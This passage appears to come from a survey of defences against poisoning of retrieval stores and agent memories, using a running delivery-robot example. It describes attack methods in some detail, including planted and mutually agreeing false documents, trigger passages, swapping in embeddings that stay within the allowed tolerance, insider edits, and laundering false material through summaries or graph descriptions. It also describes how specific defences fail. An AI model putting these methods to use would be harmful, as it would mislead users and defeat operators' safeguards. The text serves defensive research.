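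n_right − n_rival > 2k′

where n_right and n_rival are the votes in a clean store. If all five genuine passages support the lift, its lead of five is enough to survive one or two replacements but not three. If only three support it and two say nothing, the guarantee covers one replacement.

Voting could also limit the harm from a true passage that contains a trigger word. Even if an attacker has trained the model to react to the word, the passage would affect only the vote based on it. Voting wouldn't help against AgentPoison, Chen and colleagues' attack, if the planted records fill all the top retrieval results.

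Reading passages separately stops the model from combining them. This helps against Zhang and colleagues' two-part falsehoods, which mislead only when combined, but it can also cause mistakes with genuine passages. For example, if one rule sends parcels by the freight lift and another closes the lift on Fridays, a robot may still choose the lift on a Friday.

*PRA-RAG* (2026) also offers a mathematical limit on the effect of poisoned passages. It samples combinations of passages and uses their positions in the embedding space to find a reliable subset. It reduced attack success to 1% in the best case, with 71% accuracy.

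### Thirteen attacks against seven defences

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tested RobustRAG, TrustRAG and five other defences against 13 attacks on five standard question collections. The system retrieved five passages per question and answered with GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model. Seven of the attacks were designed to produce a particular wrong answer. The other six were designed to make the system refuse to answer, three of them only when a question contained a trigger.

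These conditions were hard for any defence. The retrieval scores imply that the attacker planted five passages per question, and in many tests nearly everything the model read was poisoned. RobustRAG's guarantee is of little use when almost every vote comes from a poisoned passage.

The table gives averages over the five collections. The third column covers the seven attacks that aimed to produce a wrong answer. The last column comes from tests of Phantom, a trigger attack. Phantom's passages were almost never retrieved, so this column shows roughly how much each defence harms performance on ordinary questions. The column slightly favours the undefended system, because the researchers left out questions that this system refused to answer.

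| Defence | What it does | Attacker's answer given | Correct answers with almost no poison retrieved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 86% | 98% |
| Norm check | Discards passages with unusually long embeddings | 85% | 97% |
| Perplexity | Discards surprising text | 83% | 98% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the question before searching | 82% | 80% |
| InstructRAG | Makes the model explain how the passages support its answer | 59% | 93% |
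| AstuteRAG | Merges the passages with what the model remembers | 56% | 94% |
| RobustRAG | Answers from each passage separately | 33% | 79% |
| TrustRAG | Clusters the passages, then uses the model's knowledge | 7% | 72% |

The norm check had almost no effect, as we would expect with cosine similarity, which ignores an embedding's length.

Filtering by perplexity worked against some optimised text. It cut the success of a version of AgentPoison from 100% to 40% on MS MARCO and 57% on HotpotQA, but had no effect on Natural Questions. The researchers say a reliable threshold is hard to choose because a store mixes texts from many sources. They didn't test true passages with a trigger, because their version of AgentPoison added an instruction to refuse.

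InstructRAG and AstuteRAG did much better against attacks meant to make the model refuse to answer. Without a defence, the three attacks of this kind that need no trigger succeeded 59–87% of the time on Natural Questions. Each method reduced these rates to 8% or less. With RobustRAG, one of the three attacks still succeeded 53% of the time.

Choosing a different language model helped less than using the better defences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most resistant of the ten models tested, all from 2024 and 2025. Planted instructions to give a false answer still succeeded against it 65% of the time, compared with 83–94% for the others.

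### Did TrustRAG find the poison or ignore the store?

In the benchmark, TrustRAG often discarded every retrieved passage, even when all of them were genuine, so the model had to answer from memory. TrustRAG's apparent clear win may therefore have little to do with telling good passages from bad.

The accuracy figures fit this explanation. On Natural Questions, TrustRAG answered 68–72% of questions correctly under the seven wrong-answer attacks, and 67–73% when the researchers added many more genuine passages to the store. If the model had been using those passages, its accuracy should have improved. FLARE, which searches only when the model is unsure of its first answer, had similar results. The same attacks succeeded against it 4–12% of the time, and it answered 64–68% of questions correctly.

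GPT-4o-mini can answer many encyclopedia questions without retrieval, but it has no information about the freight lift in a particular office building. If a delivery robot discarded its site rules to avoid false ones, it would also lose the correct ones.

### More genuine passages

The benchmark's researchers also tested whether a store with more correct information would resist poisoning. For each target question, they used GPT-4o-mini to write five extra passages supporting the correct answer, or 30 in a larger version. This weakened every attack that had worked well before. The table gives average success rates over the five collections:

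| Attack | Original store | 5 passages added | 30 passages added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zou and colleagues' black-box attack | 76% | 23% | 6% |
| Planted instruction to give a false answer | 95% | 21% | 7% |
| Planted instruction to refuse | 87% | 1% | Under 1% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 90% | 11% | 1% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 94% | 55% | 25% |

The exception was CorruptRAG-AK, which rewrites a fixed template to read like ordinary knowledge and is designed to make each planted passage persuasive by itself. With five genuine passages added to Natural Questions, Zou and colleagues' attack got slightly more of its passages retrieved, but it succeeded only 11% of the time, compared with 50% for CorruptRAG-AK.

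The added passages also show why clustering is risky. Much like Zou and colleagues' poison, each began with the target question, followed by machine-written text that supported one answer. When no poison reached the search results, TrustRAG's filter discarded all of the genuine passages in every expanded collection, compared with 26–50% in the original collections.

Real stores rarely contain 30 passages that begin with the user's exact question, so the results probably overstate the effect of extra information. They still support the idea that a vote depends on how many retrieved passages are correct and how many are poisoned. In the original Natural Questions store, most searches returned only one passage with the correct answer, so one poisoned passage could have forced a tie.

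### Letting the writer see only approved claims

A model that detects a contradiction may still repeat the false claim. In *Cordon-MAS*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) instructed DeepSeek-Chat to look for contradictions and ignore suspicious information, but the attack's success rate fell only from 34% to 24%. They conclude that detecting poison is not enough, and that the component that writes the answer should never read retrieved text.

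Their system, Cordon-MAS, divides the work between four components:

1. The Extractor is the only one that reads the raw documents. It turns each relevant statement into a claim with a subject, a relation, an object and a source.
2. The Auditor compares the claims and rejects those with too much influence and too little support.
3. The Gate decides whether the approved claims are enough to answer the question. If they are insufficient or contradict each other, the system declines to answer.
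4. The Synthesizer writes the answer from the approved claims alone.

The Auditor scores each claim c by

R(c) = I(c) · (1 − S(c))

Here I(c) measures how much the answer would change without the claim. S(c) is the share of claims about the same subject, from other documents, that agree with it. The Auditor approves a claim if R is at most 0.45, rejects it above 0.65, and sets aside anything between. The values below are invented:

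| Claim | Influence | Support | Risk | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False notice about the lift, in one document | 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 | Rejected |
| True rule about the lift, in one document | 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 | Rejected |
| False notice, supported by two of three other claims | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.30 | Approved |

The formula treats true and false rules the same when only one document supports them. It also counts documents rather than authors, so an attacker can plant several agreeing documents to give a false rule the support it lacks.

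### Does Cordon-MAS work?

The main test used about 50 questions from each of five collections, and the planted text came from Confundo, a tool from Hu and colleagues that writes poisoned passages. The attacker's claim appeared in 2.1% of answers, compared with 27.5% for an undefended system and 14.3% for RobustRAG, but the 2.1% represents only five successful attacks.

Cordon-MAS did much worse in a larger test on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims. In the first test, of 50 questions, 2% of attacks succeeded. In the larger one, of 100 different questions, 46.9% succeeded, compared with 65.3% against the undefended system. Adding a check on whether each claim is plausible, based on the model's own knowledge, lowered the rate to 26.5%. Yu and colleagues consider the larger test more reliable for SciFact.

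There are other reasons for caution. Yu and colleagues describe the standard attack as one planted document per question, but by their own counts, searches on SciFact returned almost five planted documents per question. The Auditor's published instructions also have a space for "clean reference claims", although the defence is supposed to work without knowing which documents are genuine. If the tests supplied such claims, the results would make the system look better than it is.

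The ablation tests, which removed one component at a time, cast doubt on the central idea. Attacks succeeded an average of 6% of the time with all four components, 29% without the Gate and 41% without the Auditor. Without the Auditor, the Synthesizer still saw only structured claims, not the raw text, yet the attack succeeded more often than it had against the undefended system in the main test. Although this compares separate runs, it suggests that the protection came mainly from checking the claims. A false statement is still false in a structured format, but the format might help more against hidden commands, which are harder to express as claims.

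Cordon-MAS answered only 60% of ordinary questions. Its answers were more accurate than the undefended system's, so it still answered about 49% of all questions correctly, compared with 53%. It declined to answer many questions that the undefended system got wrong, which could suit a robot that can stop and ask for help. It also cost 2.8 times as much to run and took 2.2 times as long. It did worst on HotpotQA, where it answered 40% of questions, because the Extractor handles each document separately and can miss conclusions that depend on two of them.

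### When the poisoned documents agree

Yu and colleagues also designed attacks against their own system. When several planted documents supported each other, 70.3% of the false claims passed the Auditor, compared with 31.5% when the attacker only imitated the style of genuine claims. They estimated the effect on final answers by scaling other results, so we don't know how often these attacks would change an answer.

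CorruptRAG-AS presents a false claim as a correction of an older view. In a test that measured final answers, with five such documents planted for each SciFact question, the attack succeeded 62% of the time against an undefended system and 60% against Cordon-MAS. The Auditor's comparison was almost useless because the planted documents agreed with each other.

The plausibility check reduced the rate to 26%. Its weakness, like TrustRAG's, is that it relies on what the model already knows. Park and colleagues found a similar limit with security agents, where comparing sources failed when no correct write-up existed.

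### Agreement between knowledge sources

A system could track which sources have been reliable instead of treating every document alike. *Combating Knowledge Corruption in Agent Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces SecureCollaRAG for an agent that consults several separate sources, such as the records of different hospitals. The vote is between these sources, not between agents.

Each source returns its five best documents. A server links documents with similar content and subject matter, and a neural network gives each one a credibility score from 0 to 1. The score reflects the document's wording, its links to other documents and its source's past record. A language model checks borderline documents for conflicts with common sense, and the server discards those that still score too low. It then updates the source's reliability r:

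new r = β · old r + (1 − β) · average credibility of its documents

β sets how slowly reputations change. With β = 0.9, a source that has earned a reliability of 0.95 would still have 0.86 after returning nothing but documents with a score of zero. An attacker could exploit this by supplying genuine documents for months before planting a false one.

The researchers tested SecureCollaRAG with DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model. Under Zou and colleagues' attack, the system cut the failure rate from 79% to 5% on questions about medical notes and from 73% to 16% on Natural Questions. Under the researchers' own attack, which makes subtle changes to genuine documents, the rate fell from 32% to 6% on the medical notes and from 65% to 27% on Natural Questions. The failure rate counts any answer that a judge model marks as wrong, so some of the remaining failures may be ordinary mistakes.

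A simpler filter, which discards documents with too many keywords, sometimes did better than SecureCollaRAG. For example, with Qwen2.5-14B (2024) and the medical notes, it limited Zou and colleagues' attack to 14%, compared with 24%. Wang and colleagues also trained their network on documents made with the subtle attack, so it may do worse against an attack it hasn't seen.

The paper proves that the long-run risk of accepting a poisoned document is at most e^(−γ), where a larger γ means that the network separates poisoned documents from genuine ones more clearly. With γ = 3, the limit is about 5%. But the proof assumes that the network can separate the two, that attackers control fewer than half of the sources, and that they don't coordinate. The paper calls its system "Byzantine-tolerant", a term from distributed computing for systems that keep working when some parts send false information.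 That term usually also covers parts that coordinate, which this proof excludes.

### Are the sources independent and mostly honest?

Voting works best when sources fail independently. Suppose each of five sources has a 10% chance of being false. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are false is

10 · 0.1³ · 0.9² + 5 · 0.1⁴ · 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009

or about 0.9%. If all five copied the same original, the chance would be 10%, the same as for one source. The vote would still be unanimous, so its result would look more certain than it was.

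Voting can fail even when most passages in the store are unpoisoned, because the system counts only the passages the search returns. An attacker who controls three of five retrieved passages has a majority, however small their share of the whole store. In Zou and colleagues' attack, poisoned passages usually took nearly all five places.

An agent's own memories can make a poisoned passage look independently confirmed. Suppose the delivery robot retrieves the notice about the loading dock, Monday's memory of following it and Wednesday's record of a successful trip. These look like three separate sources in favour of the dock, but they all trace back to the notice. The true rule about the freight lift appears only in the building's manual, so a majority vote would reject it three to one.

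*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, by Hwang, Park and colleagues, proposes estimating how reliable each source is and favouring the more reliable ones. This would let one trustworthy manual outweigh several doubtful notices. But the estimate has to come from something other than the vote, or a coordinated majority could cause the honest source to be marked as unreliable. The software also has to identify that the notice and the two memories share an origin, which it can't do from their wording.

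## Can records of origin keep poisoned passages out?

Records of origin can stop an outsider from adding passages to a store. They can also show that a notice and two memories of following it all go back to one author, but not whether that author was right. They do little against someone who is allowed to approve documents. They also fail if they stop at the document, so that the software doesn't check the embeddings or summaries made from it.

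### From the author to the robot

Suppose the manager of the delivery robot's building writes the rule about the freight lift. The rule changes form several times before the robot uses it, and the provenance record has to follow it each time:

| Form | What the record should hold |
| --- | --- |
| Author | The manager's name and a key that identifies the manager |
| Document | A fingerprint of the approved text, its version and its date |
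| Chunk | The document it came from and its place in that document |
| Embedding | The chunk's fingerprint and the name of the embedding model |
| Retrieved passage | All of the above, ready for a check before the model reads the passage |

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang want the record to survive summarisation and the writing of the answer as well.

The last row matters because someone could change a passage after it enters the store. *MutMem* (2026) describes an agent memory that checks each record's signature, fingerprint and current version at retrieval, and withholds any record it can't verify.

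### What do hashes, signatures and manifests prove?

The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short code that software computes from a text. Anyone can recompute it later and compare the result with the stored hash. *VCT* (2026), which describes a system for verifying records of conversations, states the usual assumption that any change to the text changes the hash, except with negligible probability. But an attacker who can replace both the text and the stored hash can make them match.

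A digital signature closes that gap. The manager's software combines the hash with a private key to produce the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. An attacker without the private key can't produce a valid signature for a changed text. The check is reliable only if the public key belongs to the manager.

A manifest lists approved documents and their hashes, and the publisher can sign the whole list. It also reveals documents that are missing or shouldn't be there.

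| Check that succeeds | What it shows | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hash | The text matches the recorded version | Who recorded it |
| Signature | The holder of a particular key vouched for this text | Whether the text is true, and whether someone stole the key |
| Manifest | The document is on the approved list | Whether the approver made a mistake |

If a caller posing as a lift engineer convinces the manager that the freight lift is broken, the manager may sign the false notice, which will then pass every check.

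An organisation can at least limit what one key can do. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Signed but Steerable*, studied signed "knowledge packs", which update the stores of devices that work offline. One key is enough to add a passage, but several editors have to sign to change or delete an existing one. In their tests, the device rejected all 12 attacks on the structure of an update.

### Does the embedding belong to the text?

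A knowledge pack usually contains ready-made embeddings, because computing them on a small device is slow. The pack's signature covers these embeddings but doesn't show that each one was computed from its text. An attacker inside the publishing process can therefore pair a harmless text with an embedding chosen to match a target question, and someone who reviews the text will find nothing wrong.

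The device could compute each embedding again and compare. But different processors give slightly different numbers, and a compressed embedding model can give very different ones, so the comparison needs some tolerance. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis show that an attacker can exploit any tolerance. If the best genuine passage leads its closest rival by an angle m, and the device accepts embeddings up to an angle α from the correct one, the attacker can reverse their order whenever

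m < α

Suppose two genuine passages lie 20 and 25 degrees from a query. With a tolerance of 6 degrees, the attacker can move the second to 19 degrees so that it ranks first.

Real margins are often this small. One test used a standard collection of questions about Wikipedia passages and counted only queries where the right passage normally came first. A tolerance of 2.6 degrees exposed 25% of those queries with one embedding model and 17% with another.

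The researchers also ran the attack on a small computer, a Raspberry Pi 5, using the 2024 language model Qwen2.5-3B. The attacker added a note claiming that the requested information wasn't available. With a 2.6-degree tolerance, the note rarely reached the model, and correct answers fell only from 75% to 74%. With a 25-degree tolerance, which the researchers derived from a compressed embedding model, correct answers fell to 39% and the model refused to answer half the questions.

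For stores that keep embeddings in compressed form, the researchers' solution is to check each embedding closely and then overwrite it with one the device computes itself. The attacker then can't choose the embedding, but the device has to do the work that the ready-made embeddings were meant to save. For a pack of 950 passages, this took 73 seconds with a small embedding model and 29 minutes with a larger one.

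Most operators would have to add such checks themselves. *VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) surveyed seven widely used systems for storing and searching embeddings: Qdrant, Pinecone, Weaviate, Milvus, Chroma, pgvector and FAISS. None had a built-in check that stored embeddings were unaltered, a detector for unusual embeddings as they were added, or a way to attest where an embedding came from. The survey relied on the vendors' documentation and didn't cover protections that operators add. Wanger argues that these features are missing because vendors designed the products for search and recommendation, where few people had a reason to tamper with embeddings.

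Wanger proposes VectorPin, which signs the hash of the text, the hash of its embedding and the name of the embedding model together. Any later change to the embedding makes the signature check fail. But VectorPin accepts a malicious embedding if the attacker controlled the signing, the case Feretzakis and Papaspyridis studied. An attacker could also copy in a genuine rule from another building's store, and it would pass the check unless the signature also covers the store and record the rule belongs to.

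### RAGShield's five layers

Patil (2026), in *RAGShield*, compares retrieval poisoning to an attack on a software supplier, where one corrupted component reaches every customer. RAGShield is a design for government question-answering systems, and it has five layers:

1. Admission: the software rejects documents without a valid signature. It also strips out invisible text and blocks any document in which such text makes up more than 20%.
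2. Ranking: passages from trusted sources score higher.
3. Tracking: each chunk and embedding inherits its document's trust label, and the software compares new documents with approved ones.
4. Generation: the language model sees where each passage came from and cites it.
5. Audit: the software answers, answers with a warning or refuses, and logs the decision.

The record for a document d is

A(d) = ⟨h, s, τ, k, t, σ⟩

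where h is the hash, s the source, τ its trust level, k the fingerprint of the signing key, t the time and σ the signature. The trust level runs from 1.0 for laws to 0.3 for public comments and 0.1 for unsigned material. As Patil defines it, the signature covers only h, s and t. The software must therefore look up the trust level for each source, because someone with access to the record could raise τ without invalidating the signature.

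The ranking layer multiplies similarity by trust:

score = similarity × τ^α

With α = 1, the setting in the main tests, a public comment can't score above 0.3 however well it matches the question.

Patil tested the first three layers on 500 Wikipedia passages, with 200 questions and 63 malicious documents. A separate test let an insider alter 20 approved documents. The table gives attack success rates:

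| Attacker | No defence | Admission layer only | First three layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outsider with no signature | 13.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Outsider with a forged signature | 8.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attacker who hides text in a file | 8.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider with a valid key | 8.0% | 8.0% | 0% |
| Insider who knows the defence | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Insider who alters approved documents | Not reported | Not reported | 17.5% |

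The admission layer did not stop insiders who added documents, because their signatures were valid. The comparison with approved documents did. Used alone, this comparison also stopped the outsiders, so the signatures added nothing measurable to the combined result. The trust weighting added nothing measurable either, since the attacks still failed with α set to zero. A simulated version of RobustRAG, which relies on voting, kept the success rate of every attack in the first five rows at or below 0.5% without any record of origin.

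The comparison flags a new document as a possible contradiction if its similarity to an approved one is between 0.55 and 0.92, meaning that it covers the same subject in different words. This is a serious weakness, because a legitimate update also fits that description. Patil reports no false alarms, but the comparison applies only to new documents, and the paper doesn't describe any legitimate new documents in the test.

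The insider in the last row changed a single number in each approved document, such as a year. The altered passages had an average similarity of 0.996 to the originals, and the software treated them as part of the approved collection. Comparing each document's hash with one recorded at the start would reveal the change. An insider who can also approve a new hash would get past that check, so the knowledge packs' rule that several editors must sign a change would help.

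The comparison also needs a clean collection to start from. Attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time when 5% of the documents were already poisoned, and 12.9% of the time when 10% were.

Patil also argues that if a share p of the documents has valid signatures, an outsider's success rate can be at most (1 − p) times what it was before. This is true when every document is signed, but it doesn't follow when only some are, because an attacker needs to add very few passages. Zou and colleagues succeeded about 90% of the time with five passages per question among millions of texts. If 90% of the documents were signed, the formula would limit their success rate to about 9%, but all five passages could easily be among the unsigned 10%.

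The tests used simulated signatures, and no deployed language model answered the questions. Patil acknowledges that most government documents have no signatures yet. The design therefore accepts weaker evidence, such as proof that a file came from an official website, and assigns the file a lower trust level, but Patil hasn't built that part.

### A route around the manifest

Approving documents isn't enough if the system also uses unapproved ones to build other text that the model reads. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) reports this problem in an assistant for UK building regulations. The assistant uses LightRAG, open-source software that splits documents into chunks and also has a language model extract a graph of entities and relations from them, each with a short description. The model that answers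 questions reads both the chunks and the descriptions.

The thesis tested three defences against documents containing false claims about where a rule applies. The first was a filter that compared each chunk's source with a manifest. The second checked numbers in the graph against a table of official values, and the third checked each sentence of the answer against the evidence it cited. The test used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a 2026 model, and asked each of 72 poisoned questions three times.

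| Defence | Attacker's value given | Refused | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% |
| Manifest filter | 2.3% | 0% | 85.6% |
| Check of numbers in the graph | 16.7% | 0% | 44.9% |
| Check of cited evidence | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% |
| All three | 0% | 79.6% | 16.7% |

The manifest filter was the only one of the three defenses that helped. Using all three brought the attack's success rate to zero, but mostly because the system refused to answer.

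In one run with all three defences, searches returned about 55 planted chunks per poisoned question, and the filter kept all of them from the model. But with the filter alone, the attack still succeeded in five of 216 answers, while none of 450 answers from a clean store matched the attack's target by chance. The thesis examined everything the model read for two questions on which the attack succeeded despite the filter in a later run. In all six repeats, the false claim was in the graph's descriptions and never in the chunks. LightRAG had written those descriptions from the planted documents, and no defence checked where they came from. These two questions show that an attack can take this route, but they are too few to show how often that happens.

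An honest document took the same route. The thesis added a genuine 2026 amendment to the fire safety rules and asked 20 questions that depended on it:

| Status of the amendment | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| Not in the store | 3 of 20 |
| In the store but not in the manifest | 17 of 20 |
| In the store and in the manifest | 16 of 20 |

The filter failed to shut out the amendment, and this failure makes it look as though the filter protects the store while letting in useful new documents. For 14 of the 16 questions where the thesis could trace the amendment's wording, it reached the model through the graph's descriptions. It never arrived through a chunk.

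### What should a summary inherit?

The software should give derived data the status of its least trusted source:

τ(derived) = min(τ(source 1), …, τ(source n))

Patil uses this rule when RAGShield combines several chunks. The rule would also have kept the planted claims out of LightRAG's descriptions if LightRAG had recorded which documents each description came from.

But LightRAG merges text from several documents into one description. Suppose it merges the building manual (τ = 1.0) with an unsigned notice about the lift (τ = 0.1). The merged description gets 0.1, so the manual's true rule loses its status too. An attacker could therefore suppress a genuine rule just by writing about the same lift. Keeping a separate description for each document would prevent this, and a false one could be deleted without rebuilding the rest. The thesis recommends the simpler precaution of approving documents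 before the software extracts anything from them.

The same rule would help with the delivery robot's memories of using the loading dock. If each memory inherited the unsigned notice's status, the robot wouldn't count them as independent support.

The memory software has to attach this status itself when it saves a record, because the agent's wording can hide the source. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) cites the researcher Yedidel Louck's argument that attackers can "launder" false material, for instance by getting the agent to summarise it or a trusted tool to repeat it, so that the new version looks trustworthy.

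A search can also go wrong even when every record it returns is authentic. In some agent memories, links between records affect which ones rank highest. *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory* (2026) shows that one person's links can change which of another person's genuine records the agent reads. Checking who wrote the retrieved records wouldn't reveal this. The paper proposes counting a person's links only where they touch that person's own records.

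### 360 false memories

A system could instead store untrusted material and rank it lower. Karunanidhi tested this on Aegis, a memory system that Karunanidhi's own company makes.

The test used LongMemEval, a benchmark where the answer to each question is somewhere in about 50 past conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) wrote three short false exchanges for each of 120 questions, for a total of 360 planted memories, or 1.2% of the store. These memories contained no instructions or triggers, and nobody optimised them, though they reused each question's wording. Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) answered each question from the 15 highest-ranked memories, and its accuracy fell from 85% to 30%.

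Aegis screens the content of each memory before saving it but doesn't look for false statements, and it accepted all 360. The screening works reasonably well against injected instructions, catching 83% of them on one benchmark with a false alarm rate of 3.5%. The abstract pairs the 83% with a false alarm rate of 1.5%, which comes from a simpler version of the screening that caught only 62%.

Aegis then ranks each memory m for a query q by

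score(m) = w_s · sim(q, m) + w_t · τ(m) + w_e · e(m) + w_d · d(m) + w_p · p(m)

The first two terms reward similarity and trust. The others cover the memory's past usefulness, its age and other details of its origin. Trust depends on how the memory arrived, not what it contains. Trust is 0.7 for memories from the user's own conversations and 0 for those from web pages, tool outputs and messages from other agents. Karunanidhi labelled the planted memories as untrusted.

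Suppose a user asks how many playlists they have. The true memory comes from the user's own conversation and has a similarity of 0.50. A planted one has a similarity of 0.82, because the planted memories gained 0.32 by copying the question's wording. If the last three terms are equal, we can leave them out. With w_s = 0.45 and w_t = 0.35, the scores are

true memory: 0.45 × 0.50 + 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.470

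planted memory: 0.45 × 0.82 + 0.35 × 0 = 0.369

The true memory wins. But Aegis originally came with w_s = 0.60 and w_t = 0.15, which give 0.405 for the true memory and 0.492 for the planted one. In general, trust protects the true memory only if the planted one's advantage in similarity is below

0.7 · w_t / w_s

This limit is 0.175 with the original weights and 0.544 with the new ones. The planted memories' advantage of 0.32 falls between the two.

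The new weights can also keep correct answers out. For example, a correct answer from a web page, with a similarity of 0.90, would score 0.45 × 0.90 = 0.405. An irrelevant remark from the user's own conversations, with a similarity of 0.40, would rank higher, at 0.180 + 0.245 = 0.425.

Karunanidhi therefore built two more stores. In one, about 19% of the memories were harmless but untrusted, so they outnumbered the harmful untrusted ones. In the other, the memories containing the answers were untrusted, and none of the memories were false.

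| Store | Trust weight | Correct answers | Planted memory ranked first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | Not reported | 85.0% | 0% |
| 360 planted memories | Off | 30.0% | 100% |
| 360 planted memories | 0.15 | 31.7% | 87% |
| 360 planted memories | 0.35 | 47.5% | 2% |
| Planted, plus many honest untrusted memories | Off | 31.7% | 100% |
| Planted, plus many honest untrusted memories | 0.35 | 70.0% | 0% |
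| Answers untrusted, nothing planted | Off | 85.8% | Not applicable |
| Answers untrusted, nothing planted | 0.35 | 4.2% | Not applicable |

The original weight had no statistically detectable effect. The higher weight raised accuracy to 70% in the store with many unpoisoned memories from untrusted sources, but none of those memories contained an answer. Ranking untrusted memories lower therefore removed distractions as well as poison, which makes the result look better than it would in ordinary use.

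In the last store, the higher weight kept every memory containing an answer out of the top 15 for all 120 questions. Claude mostly said it didn't know. An attacker could exploit this by getting genuine information labelled as untrusted. Few real stores would hold all their answers in untrusted memories, but Karunanidhi estimates that the loss is proportional, so a store with 10% of its answers in untrusted memories would lose the answers to about 10% of its questions.

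The higher weight also kept out honest memories more thoroughly than planted ones. No honest untrusted memory reached the top 15 in either of the new stores. In the original poisoned store, planted memories still made up 8.8% of what Claude read, presumably because they closely matched the questions.

Karunanidhi concludes that adding trust to the score is the wrong approach, and suggests limiting how many of the retrieved memories can be untrusted. Nobody has tested this on Aegis yet. Without any defence, planted memories made up 20% of the top 15, or three per question, so a limit of three would have let them all in. A stricter limit would keep some out, but because the planted memories were worded to match the question, they would probably take the places left for untrusted memories ahead of harmless ones.

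### What does it cost to exclude new sources?

RAGShield's ranking has a similar problem. With α = 1, a public comment that matches a question perfectly scores lower than any law with a similarity above 0.3. For legal and medical questions, RAGShield also excludes every source with a trust level below 0.8, including reports from the US government's audit office.

In the test with the fire safety amendment, the filter seemed harmless only because the amendment got past it. Without the amendment, the assistant answered three of the 20 questions correctly instead of 16 or 17. A filter that worked completely would have left it in much the same position, and builders would have received outdated fire safety rules with no sign that anything was missing.

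New material is often urgent, like the write-ups of new vulnerabilities that Park and colleagues' security agents needed. If the freight lift really does break down, the first report may be an unsigned note from a caretaker, and a robot that ignores the note will keep going to the broken lift.

Patil estimates that the computing takes only about 6 milliseconds to check a document and 10 milliseconds per question. Keeping someone available to approve new documents is the greater burden. If approval takes a week, staff will be tempted to bypass it, and an attacker's document could then enter the same way. An organisation could give caretakers their own keys for short notices that expire after a day, but it would still have to decide what such a notice may authorise a robot to do.

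## What can stop a poisoned retrieval from becoming an action?

Software can let a passage inform a decision without letting it authorise an action. Just before the agent acts, the software checks where each value in the planned action came from, and blocks the action if an important value came from a source that isn't authorised to supply it. When the software has an accurate record of every value's origin, these checks stop almost all attempts to redirect an action. They are much less effective when false and true passages arrive through the same search, as they usually do in retrieval poisoning.

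### One tool call, value by value

Suppose the delivery robot has retrieved the false notice about the freight lift, and its language model now asks the control software to make a delivery. The request is a tool call with four arguments:

| Argument | Value | Origin | May this origin supply it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Item | The parcel at the front desk | User's request | Yes |
| Destination | Laboratory on the fourth floor | User's request | Yes |
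| Route | Through the loading dock | Unsigned notice | No |
| Message to the laboratory | The lift is out of order, so the parcel may be late | Unsigned notice | Yes |

The call should be blocked because of the route, which determines where the robot goes. The message comes from the same notice but only passes on information, so it may mislead the laboratory staff but can't move the robot.

A check that makes one decision for the whole call can't treat these two values differently. If it blocks every call containing text from the notice, it also blocks a call that has the correct route and only mentions the notice in the message. If it allows every call containing that text, the robot goes to the loading dock.

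### A rule for each argument

In *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) built a monitor called PACT that works this way. In their example, an agent summarises a web page and emails the summary to the user's boss. PACT allows the page to supply the body of the email but not the recipient.

PACT gives every argument a role, such as target, command, password or content. Each role has a minimum level of trust and may also have a list of forbidden origins. Before a call runs, each value v has to satisfy

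τ(v) ≥ τ_min and O(v) ∩ F = ∅

where τ(v) is the value's trust level, O(v) is the set of sources that contributed to it, and F is the set of forbidden origins. When the agent combines two values, the result gets the lower trust level and the origins of both, so an attacker can't hide a bad source by having the agent rewrite its text.

Fan and colleagues prove that a monitor with one decision per call can't always match this. The proof compares two emails whose bodies both include text from a web page. The user chose the recipient of one, while the recipient of the other came from the page. Both calls contain untrusted text, so the monitor has to block both or allow both.

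In 17 test scenarios where the researchers supplied the correct roles and origins, PACT blocked every attack and allowed every legitimate action. Their own version of CaMeL, a 2025 defence that they classify as working on whole calls, also blocked every attack but stopped six of the nine legitimate actions.

The researchers then ran PACT on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with injected instructions. This time the software had to work out the roles and origins itself.

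| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Tasks completed, PACT | Attacks that succeeded with no defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-turbo | 20.6% | 11.3% | 18.6% | 2 of 27 |
| Qwen-plus | 60.8% | 29.9% | 45.4% | 3 of 27 |
| Qwen-max | 46.4% | 29.9% | 38.1% | 1 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (2024) | 46.4% | 28.9% | 42.3% | 1 of 27 |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 59.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% | 3 of 27 |

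PACT stopped every attack on the last three models. The paper gives conflicting figures for the first two, 100% in one place and 96.3% in another. PACT clearly preserved more useful work than CaMeL. But only ten attacks had succeeded across all five models without a defence, so this test is weak evidence of how much security PACT adds. With Qwen-plus, the agent also failed a quarter of the tasks it could complete without PACT.

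The guarantee also depends on correct labels. On 20 real tools, the software identified an argument's role correctly 87.1% of the time and a value's origin only 77.4% of the time.

### Comparing the action with a plan

*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) presents AuthGraph, which decides where values should come from before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. A planner receives only the user's request and the list of tools. It writes down the expected calls and the tool that may supply each important value. Other software then compares the agent's actual calls with this plan.

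In the researchers' example, a user asks an agent to book a flight and a hotel for a conference. A poisoned hotel listing contains a fake flight code, and the agent tries to book that flight. The plan requires the code to come from the flight search. The software doesn't find the fake code among the two genuine ones in the search results, so it blocks the booking. If the software had checked only whether the agent was allowed to book flights, the booking would have gone through.

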